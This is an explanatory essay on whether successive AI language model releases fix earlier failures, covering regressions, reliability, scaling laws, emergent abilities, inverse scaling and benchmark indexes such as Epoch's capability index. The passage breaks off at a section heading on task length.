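# Whether new AI models fix the failures of earlier ones, and how far AI skills carry across domains

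## What is claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Large language models (LLMs) are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn by predicting text, and their developers release new versions every few months. Many plans for using AI, and many forecasts about it, assume that the next model will do well at whatever the current one does badly. This is sometimes true. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 published tests on 20 more recent models. They found that newer models no longer make mistakes like miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", as earlier chatbots did, but that the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot say who or what B is, has only weakened.

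### Four claims

People who say AI keeps getting better may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for the others.

The mildest claim is that average capability rises with each model generation. A model generation is one major release in a developer's line of models. Capability is what a model can do under good conditions, usually measured as the share of tasks it solves on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A new generation that scored no higher than its predecessor on a broad set of tasks, chosen beforehand, would refute the claim. A flat score on one benchmark is not enough to refute it, because the benchmark may be saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

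The claim that every task improves is much stronger than the claim that the average improves. Suppose an old model solves 60 tasks out of 100 and its successor solves 70. The successor may have gained ten tasks and lost none, or gained 25 and lost 15, and the average is the same either way. A task that the older version handled and the newer one fails is called a regression. One well-established regression refutes the claim that every task improves. A model can succeed and then fail on the same task, so a tester has to run both versions repeatedly before calling the difference a regression.

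Plans tend to rely on a third claim, that a given failure will be gone by the next release. A tester can refute it by documenting a failure in one generation and finding it again in the next. The looser claim that "some later model will fix it" can't be refuted unless it includes a date. Testers also need to agree on what "gone" means. Queen and Zou count a finding as expired once a fifth or less of the original effect remains, which is sensible for a research finding but probably too lenient for a payroll system. Performance on a task can also improve while the failure remains. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Philippe Laban and his team found that performance used to drop by 39 percent when a user spread a task over several messages instead of one. With models from GPT-5 onward the drop is 33 percent, which is an improvement but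 not enough for a plan that assumed the problem would disappear.

The final claim is that skill in one domain brings skill in others. A domain is a group of tasks that share subject matter and ways of checking an answer, such as mathematics, law or reading images. Transfer is a change in performance on one domain caused by training on another, and it can be positive or negative. Rising scores in both mathematics and law do not establish transfer, because the developer may have trained the model on both. Researchers can test for transfer by training a model on mathematics alone and comparing its legal work before and after. If the legal score stays the same or falls, the claim fails for that pair of domains, though it may still hold for another pair.

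Transfer is easy to confuse with distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it meets in use. A study of transfer compares one model before and after some training, on the same test, while a study of distribution shift keeps the model fixed and changes the cases. If a support agent handles "cancel my subscription" but struggles with "end my plan", the problem is distribution shift, regardless of how training in other subjects affected it.

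### What changes between one release and the next

A new generation can differ from the last in several ways at once, and each kind of change tends to move different tasks.

Developers can change pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They can use more or better text, make the model larger, or spend more computing power ("compute"). One benefit is more stored knowledge. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked separately whether a model could reproduce a fact when given the passage that leads up to it, and whether it could answer four differently worded questions about the fact, two of them in reverse. Scaling mostly improved the reproduction of facts. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reproduced 95 to 98 percent of the facts, so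 more pretraining can add little to storage as this test measures it. Yet when these models had to answer immediately, they could not reliably answer all four questions for 25 to 33 percent of the facts.

More computation at answer time did help. Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call "thinking". Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts a model had stored but could not produce directly. A model can therefore fail less often without having learned anything new.

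Post-training is the later training that shapes how a model answers and reasons. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) traces its effect through OpenAI's models. GPT-3 was a text predictor, and users had to steer it with examples and formatting. With GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tuned for conversation, they could just say what they wanted. A more recent form of post-training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. RLVR suits mathematics and programming, where such checks are possible. It cannot be applied as directly to a legal opinion or a condolence letter, so improvement there would have to come from transfer or other training.

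The harness is the software around a model in a test, which supplies tools, memory and instructions. Commercial products have similar software, and it has grown a great deal. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, while GPT-4.1 accepts about a million. OpenAI presents GPT-5 as a system made of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them. Afridi and colleagues argue that this makes simple comparisons between models unreliable, since the tools and the routing are now part of what users experience as the model. When a failure disappears from a product, the cause may be a better model, more reasoning or a search tool. The cause matters to a forecaster, though not to the user, because a search tool that corrects wrong dates won't help with a task where there is nothing to look up.

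### Capability, reliability and tasks with one right answer

Reliability is how consistently a model does what it can do, across repeated runs and small changes in the task. A benchmark average may not show it at all. Suppose two agents (models that act through tools, for example by booking a flight or editing a database) both succeed half the time. The first always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, while the second has an even chance on every task. Users can work with the first agent because they can learn which tasks not to give it.

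Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. The predictable agent scores 1 and the coin-flipping agent scores 0. An agent with a 90 percent success rate on every task scores only 0.64. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so the figure means little without the capability score beside it.

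Rabanser and colleagues measure how well an agent handles small changes in a task by rerunning the tests with reworded instructions, reordered data fields or simulated tool errors. They divide the new success rate by the old one and cap the result at 1, so an agent that falls from 80 percent to 60 percent gets 0.75. They also count calibration as part of reliability. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct.

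How much any of this matters depends on the task. In his early 2025 essay *Are better models better?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans separates tasks where "better" is a matter of degree from tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. Successive versions of the image generator Midjourney produced visibly better pictures from the same prompt, and each improvement was useful. Drafting an email is similar, since the user can spot a mistake and fix it. As an example of the other kind, Evans asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chatbot model at the time, how many elevator operators there were in the United States in 1980. The census put the number at 21,982. GPT-4o gave a specific wrong number without a source. On another attempt, it gave a different wrong number with a link to the correct census document.

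Both answers were hallucinations, meaning confident statements that are false or that their cited source does not support. Claude, Anthropic's model, declined to try and warned that it would probably hallucinate. This is an example of abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". GPT-4o is a model from 2024, so its trouble with this question does not show how current models perform. Evans's reasoning is less dated than his example. If a user has to redo the work to tell whether an answer is right, a model that is right more often saves that user very little effort.

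The distinction is not absolute, because even if each answer is either right or wrong, a model's error rate over many answers is a matter of degree. Evans partly concedes this when he allows that models might converge on being right 99.99 percent of the time, at which point it may not matter whether they "understand" anything. The distinction is better understood as a threshold, the error rate below which people can stop checking the answers. A long run of real improvements may not change how someone can use the model until one of them crosses that threshold. Good calibration can make the threshold easier to reach, because a user who can trust the model's confidence estimates needs to check only the low-confidence answers.

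### The jagged frontier

The best-known description of uneven AI capability comes from a 2023 experiment. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short training in prompting. About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a niche market, a job of 18 small tasks. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked about 25 percent faster, and earned average marks of 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10, against 4.4 for those without it.

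The remaining consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interview notes held details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants got it right, compared with 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those with GPT-4 plus the training. The AI-assisted recommendations still scored higher for coherence.

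Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of work a "jagged technological frontier". Tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it, and the person often cannot tell which side a task is on. The experiment is good evidence that tasks GPT-4 would get wrong existed in ordinary consulting work and that they did damage. It cannot show how common they were, because the researchers looked for such a task and tested it beforehand.

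The study is also dated. According to Harvard Business School (2026), it was formally published in *Organization Science* in March 2026, when GPT-4 was three years old. The picture of a frontier still helps separate the claims. If average capability rises, the area inside the frontier grows. If performance improves on every task, the frontier moves outward at every point. A regression is a point where it moves inward.

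### Where people disagree

Some observers hold that AI progress is broad, so most current failures will soon be fixed. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, says in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of a study published in April 2026, which reported that doctoral students outperform generative AI on written questions but took all its AI answers from GPT-4o. The strongest support for this view is the retest by Queen and Zou, in which 44 percent of the findings had expired and another 34 percent had weakened, although it appeared as a blog post without peer review, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*.

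But Finlayson also says that companies spend their time on models "that respond to observed problems", and developers are most likely to have seen the widely cited failures. If they fix those one by one, famous failures will disappear quickly while general ability improves much less, and a business with an obscure, unpublished problem should expect to wait longer for a fix.

Others accept that progress is real but say it is uneven. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over two years, on two benchmarks, and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. On this view, asking whether the next model will be better is too vague to be useful unless one specifies the task and whether the user needs it done once or every time.

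A third group argues that some limits come from training models to predict text, and that new models trained this way will reduce but not remove them. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) calls both the reversal curse and failures of composition "fundamental". In a failure of composition, a model solves two problems separately but fails when they are joined. The survey uses "fundamental" to mean that the failures affect many kinds of task, which does not by itself make them permanent.

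The original experiment on reversal strengthens the argument. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented facts, such as the name of a made-up film director followed by the title of her film. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the models were given the description, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Researchers have since reduced the problem by changing the training objective. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that the repaired models seem to store each fact separately in each direction, which looks more like learning it twice than understanding it.

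Afridi and colleagues go further and list hallucination, sensitivity to wording and uneven performance across domains as limitations that have remained from GPT-3 to GPT-5. Their evidence is a review of system cards, product documents and earlier studies. Such a review can show that a failure still occurs, but it is poorly suited to measuring whether the failure has become ten times rarer, which would be enough of an improvement for many users. Evans calls error rates a fundamental property of the technology "as far as we know", and adds that no existing theory can predict whether more scale will change this.

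## Scaling laws and what they predict for a single task

Scaling laws provide much of the support for the mildest of the four claims, that average capability rises with each generation. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's size and the amount of text it trains on to how badly it predicts new text. This prediction error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. If the model gave the right token a 50 percent chance, its loss on that token is 0.69, and if it gave a 10 percent chance, the loss is 2.3.

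An early version, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), described the loss with power laws in model size and training time. The form most researchers use today comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers estimate A, B, E and the exponents a and b from many finished training runs. Each doubling of size or data helps less than the one before. If a were 0.3, doubling the parameters would shrink the second term by 19 percent, and doubling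 them again would shrink what was left by another 19 percent.

Developers use the formula to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on. A training run needs roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on less text. The 2022 fit suggested that DeepMind's Gopher model, with 280 billion parameters, was far too large, and that the best size for the same compute was about 40 billion.

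The scaling-law formula has no term for any particular task. The loss it predicts is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any one skill. If a skill affects only one token in 100,000, a model can gain or lose it without noticeably changing the average.

### Small gains per step, large gains per task

Even when a model's accuracy on each step improves smoothly, its success rate on the whole task may not look smooth. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right with probability p finishes the task with probability p²⁰. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to calculate that success drops below half after about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps.

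| Accuracy per step | Success on a 20-step task | Steps at which success drops below half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

Judged only by finished tasks, the model goes from nearly always failing to usually succeeding, although its accuracy per step rises by only nine points. A test of single steps can instead understate progress, since the gain of less than one point per step in the last row would barely show up on it but makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

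The arithmetic assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a list that paired common words with numbers, naming one word per turn, and asking for a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right. But without written-out reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns, because accuracy per step dropped as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason before answering were not affected. GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps.

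### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores jumped.

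The most useful example for a forecaster is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, using about eight times as much training compute, so even GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a design flaw.

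In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that emergence might be a mirage, because scores like exact match give no credit for a nearly correct answer (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). If researchers instead measure the probability a model assigns to the correct tokens, the sudden jump often becomes a smooth curve, as in the 20-step example. Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility, but noted that jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where the model does not have to get a long answer entirely right.

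*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objected that the smooth measure can be the wrong one. A multiple-choice question tests whether a model can tell the right option from the wrong ones, and a model can give the right option more probability without getting better at that. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the 2024 paper concluded that emergent abilities appear once the loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains even with continuous measures.

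Later work partly supports both sides. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The researchers tested whether the models could add numbers longer than any they had trained on. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not. As size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually, while the most common result jumped. Anyone who trains one model per size will usually see only the jump. The two groups also appeared with a continuous measure, so the scoring rule did not create them.

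They found a similar split in a real language model. They reset the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B 80 times and retrained each copy on a mix of news and exam questions. Some copies never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and scored near zero, while others scored at least 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing. With the same mix, copies of a model three times the size consistently scored around chance or above. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps to the point in training when a model learns which earlier words to use for the task.

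So some jumps come from the scoring, and others are real but depend partly on luck. When luck is involved, a forecast should give the probability that the next model will have the skill. Both studies relied on small models, and nobody knows how much luck matters in the biggest ones, because training one of them dozens of times would cost too much.

### How often a single task follows a trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted 46 tasks by the shape of their performance curves and found that only 18, or 39 percent, closely followed a straight line when plotted against a suitable transformation of the loss. Several research groups have claimed that extending such a line predicts task performance, and the 46 tasks come from one of the studies behind this claim, by Gadre and colleagues (2024). On the other 28 tasks, performance fell with scale,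 changed direction, was too noisy to read, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

The 39 percent is the share of tasks whose improvement a straight line could have predicted. The share that improved is higher, because it includes tasks that stayed flat and then improved sharply. Some of the irregularity comes from how the experiments were run. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second project and found that three behaved differently. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one project and rose steadily in the other, which had used a different number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in the second project, but only because its models were too similar in loss to reveal one.

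The best rival result comes from Apple. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) relates benchmark scores directly to compute, without using the loss as an intermediate step. Its formula is −log Q = A/Cᵃ, where Q is the share of questions answered correctly, adjusted for guessing where needed, C is training compute, and A and a are fitted separately for each benchmark. The team ran 130 training experiments. To test the formula, they fitted it to the smaller runs and predicted scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

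This is good evidence that benchmark scores can be predictable, but Krajewski and colleagues made prediction easier than it is for an outsider. They used one architecture, kept the data mix and the ratio of text to parameters fixed, and left out of the fit any run that scored within five points of chance, which is where scores on a skill sit before they jump. A benchmark score is also an average over many questions. They cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which noted that results on individual questions can get worse with scale while the total rises smoothly. A business with one recurring failure is trying to predict the equivalent of a single question.

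In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about the laws for loss. They found that models with as few as four million parameters follow a scaling law, but that researchers miss it if they don't tune the training settings thoroughly. No law was visible with 4 combinations of settings per model size, but with 256 the law was accurate. For tasks, they rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their size or architecture differs. That finding holds only if the pretraining data stay the same, and better data are one of the main things developers look for between generations.

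*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network, used instead of one formula for every task, that predicts a task's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and the loss on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, it outperformed a standard S-shaped formula by 44 percent on average. The method still requires past results on the task, which most users do not have for the failure that bothers them.

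### Tasks on which larger models do worse

The clearest evidence against steady improvement came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that 11 of the 99 entries won prizes. None won a prize at the top two levels, partly because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world.

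One winner, NeQA, took ordinary multiple-choice questions and inserted the word "not". In a typical question, the model has to pick what a beagle is not a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". The smallest models could not handle the format and guessed. Larger ones could identify a beagle as a dog but overlooked the "not" and chose "dog", so many scored below chance. McKenzie and colleagues call the easier question, the one without "not", a distractor task. A model that learns the distractor task first will get worse at the real task for a while.

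If that explanation is right, a still larger model should handle the "not" correctly and recover. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest, on the 11 tasks. Performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and still declined on the other four. In another of the contest's tasks, Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge a bet by its odds instead of by how it turned out. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5. Extending that trend would have predicted a further drop for GPT-4, but its accuracy was 100 percent.

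A failure can persist after an upturn. The largest PaLM still did worse on NeQA than the smallest. In Memo Trap, another winning task, models had to end a quote beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of the familiar "fonder". GPT-4 did worse on it than every GPT-3 model. Results also depend heavily on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, the four remaining downward trends became flat or U-shaped, and when the example included written-out reasoning, performance on NeQA improved steadily with model size.

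All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer work still finds inverse scaling, but as an exception. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared smaller and larger models from four families that read both images and text, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. The larger model did clearly worse in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the share was 14 percent. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable models do better at forecasting when the test scores yes-or-no predictions, but worse when it scores the whole range of outcomes they considered possible, because they put too much weight on one outcome. This pattern has not reversed in the strongest models tested.

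### When longer reasoning hurts

Since late 2024 developers have also improved models by letting them reason for longer before they answer, though this too can make them worse on some tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks designed to show this. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and has to say how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1, given five distracting statements and left to choose how long to reason, dropped from 70 percent accuracy in its shortest answers to 30 percent in its longest. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier on this task.

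Gema and colleagues were looking for failures, so their results can't show how often longer reasoning makes performance worse. They found no decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Performance on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks hardly declined with longer reasoning either, which suggests that model size and reasoning length cause different failures.

Later studies found the effect on less contrived problems. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) estimates that extra reasoning starts to do harm after about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) repeatedly checked what six models would answer if they stopped reasoning at that point. Averaged over the benchmarks, their final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below its peak. Users could not recover all of that loss, because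 the peak is known only afterwards. Much of the extra reasoning is merely wasteful, and *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes it from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Still, a new model that reasons for longer by default could fail on simple questions that its predecessor got right.

### What this means for the next release

Most of these results come from models that differ mainly in size, training compute or reasoning length. A new generation usually also differs in post-training, which the formula for loss leaves out. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to include it. They collected the scores of thousands of post-trained open models on six benchmarks and estimated a limit that only about 2 percent of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They then checked whether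 a limit fitted on older models held for newer ones.

The limit held for four of the six benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and general reasoning, where the share of newer models below it stayed within two percentage points of what the fit implied. On difficult mathematics the limit kept rising, as developers got better results from the same amount of pretraining compute. Models compared before and after post-training showed a similar pattern. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, they were already close to the limit before post-training, but in mathematics and in following instructions they were far below it. A forecast based on compute alone is therefore likely to be too low for the skills that post-training improves most. Scaling laws do not show whether those gains carry over to other domains.

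Zhang and colleagues also tested each limit only on models released in the following three months, a shorter period than many plans cover.

A developer that keeps its data and methods fixed can use scaling laws to predict a larger model's loss, and often its benchmark averages. Outsiders usually cannot do this for commercial models. *On the Limits of Scale* excluded them because their parameter counts are unknown, and the formula requires both parameter count (N) and training data size (D). A user concerned with a particular failure would learn more by running the same cases on the last few releases, although a decline in performance over two or three versions may still reverse, as it did with Hindsight Neglect.

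## Benchmark scores across successive models

Scores from successive models on the same benchmark are the most direct evidence that newer models do better, but few benchmarks last long enough to provide them. Once the best models saturate a test, researchers move on to a harder one, and nobody can compare 60 percent on the new test with 90 percent on the old one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to place models on a single scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. The index launched with nearly 40 benchmarks, and OpenAI's newer models score much higher on it than its older ones.

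| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Scores on the index rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 16 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The early part of the rise included a long pause. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index longer than any other model has, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

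Scores have kept rising since September. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the ECI. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranks the same two models first and second on its own Intelligence Index. GPT-6.2 Astra scores five points higher on that index than GPT-6 Astra, which came out about eleven weeks earlier (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

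The gains are also broad. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores for that model and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on 11 benchmarks, from programming to robotics. The newer model did better on all of them, by 4.6 to 37.3 percentage points. Developers choose which results to publish, so these scores cannot rule out regressions elsewhere. They are still good evidence for the mildest claim, that average capability rises.

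### How the index works

Anson Ho and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model gets one number for its capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. Together they give the score to expect:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ, called a sigmoid, converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. This is possible because different models have taken some of the same tests. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their scores on B make it possible to compare their scores on A and C.

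Only the gap between capability and difficulty matters, so the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The table below applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 150.

| Model's capability | Expected score, slope 0.2 | Expected score, slope 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 12% | 38% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 88% | 62% |
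| 170 | 98% | 73% |

On the steep benchmark, a ten-point gain in capability raises the score by 38 percentage points in the middle of the range but by only 10 near the top. A test that models mostly fail can therefore saturate within a few releases, and a curve that flattens just below 100 percent doesn't mean that progress has slowed.

Epoch treats the scale as linear, so a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. Similarly, the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The objection doesn't affect the ranking of models, but it weakens any claim about how fast they improve, because another formula would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others. Epoch has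 one outside check. When it launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task that models could complete.

### FrontierMath

Among hard benchmarks, scores have probably risen most steeply on FrontierMath Tier 4, a small set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 percent, according to a September 2026 report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI reported 97.6 percent for *GPT-6 Astra*, 87.8 for both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 73.2 for Claude Opus 5, according to the software company Vellum. QbitAI reports that GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

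The first and last scores in this series come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the early failures may therefore have been correct answers marked wrong, but that can't account for most of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best model at launch had deserved credit for all of them, it would have scored below 50 percent.

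The same figures show that progress on FrontierMath can be uneven from one release to the next. Anthropic's update from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 brought no gain, while an OpenAI model solved nearly all the remaining problems.

### What a single number hides

The formula gives each model a single capability number, so it cannot show that a model is strong in mathematics but weak at reading charts. Suppose a model with a capability of 160 scores 50 percent on the steep benchmark in the table above, where the formula predicts 88 percent. The 38-point gap remains as an error in the fit and lowers the model's capability estimate a little, or hardly at all if the model has taken many other tests. According to notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, these errors show a pattern, so they are not pure noise.

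A weakness that all models share is even harder to spot. If none of them can do a task, the fitting procedure gives that benchmark a high difficulty, and if they all improve slowly, it gives the benchmark a shallow slope. In both cases the scores fit the formula, so there is no error left to reveal the weakness.

Epoch AI partly addresses this problem by calculating separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on the mathematics tests as a typical model with an overall score of 160. Epoch needs at least two benchmarks in a domain to calculate a separate score, so a rarely tested skill doesn't get one.

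The overall number also depends on which benchmarks go into it. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber, describes how Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in one week in September 2026. At first Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61. Four days later the company dropped a saturated science test and added new ones, and the lead shrank to 57 to 55. Three days later it added tests of command-line work and workflow automation, and both models scored 53. The models had not changed, but Fable 5.1 was better at knowledge-heavy work and scientific computing and GPT-6 Astra at the newly added tasks, so the result depended on how many tests of each kind the index contained.

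### The general factor

Despite these differences, benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain the scores.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for a similar factor in AI models. The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If all scores rose and fell together, the first component would capture all the variation, and if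 the skills were unrelated, the components would be about equally large.

Even random numbers produce components of some size, so Epoch compared its results with random tables of the same shape. One component was much larger than chance would produce, a second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Models that scored high on the borderline component were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and apparently at mathematics. Epoch named this component "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

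A borderline result from 2025 could have been due to chance, but part of the pattern appeared again a year later. In Anthropic's own table, Fable 5.1 scored 44.8 percent on Chartography, a test of reading charts, while GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0 percent. Fable 5.1 also trailed by about ten points on FrontierMath. However, GPT-6 Astra also beat it on both agentic programming tests in the table, even though agentic programming was supposed to be Fable 5.1's strength.

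Other studies differ on how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. The number depends on which tests and models researchers include.

Benchmarks also agree partly because old models are compared with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations even for skills on which current models diverge. Epoch AI measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and it includes pairs with as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.9 or more about 4 percent of the time by chance.

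Even a strong correlation would not show that one skill produces another. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies grow together because both increase with age. Similarly, developers usually work on several domains at once, so a general factor would appear even without transfer between them.

### The length of tasks models can finish

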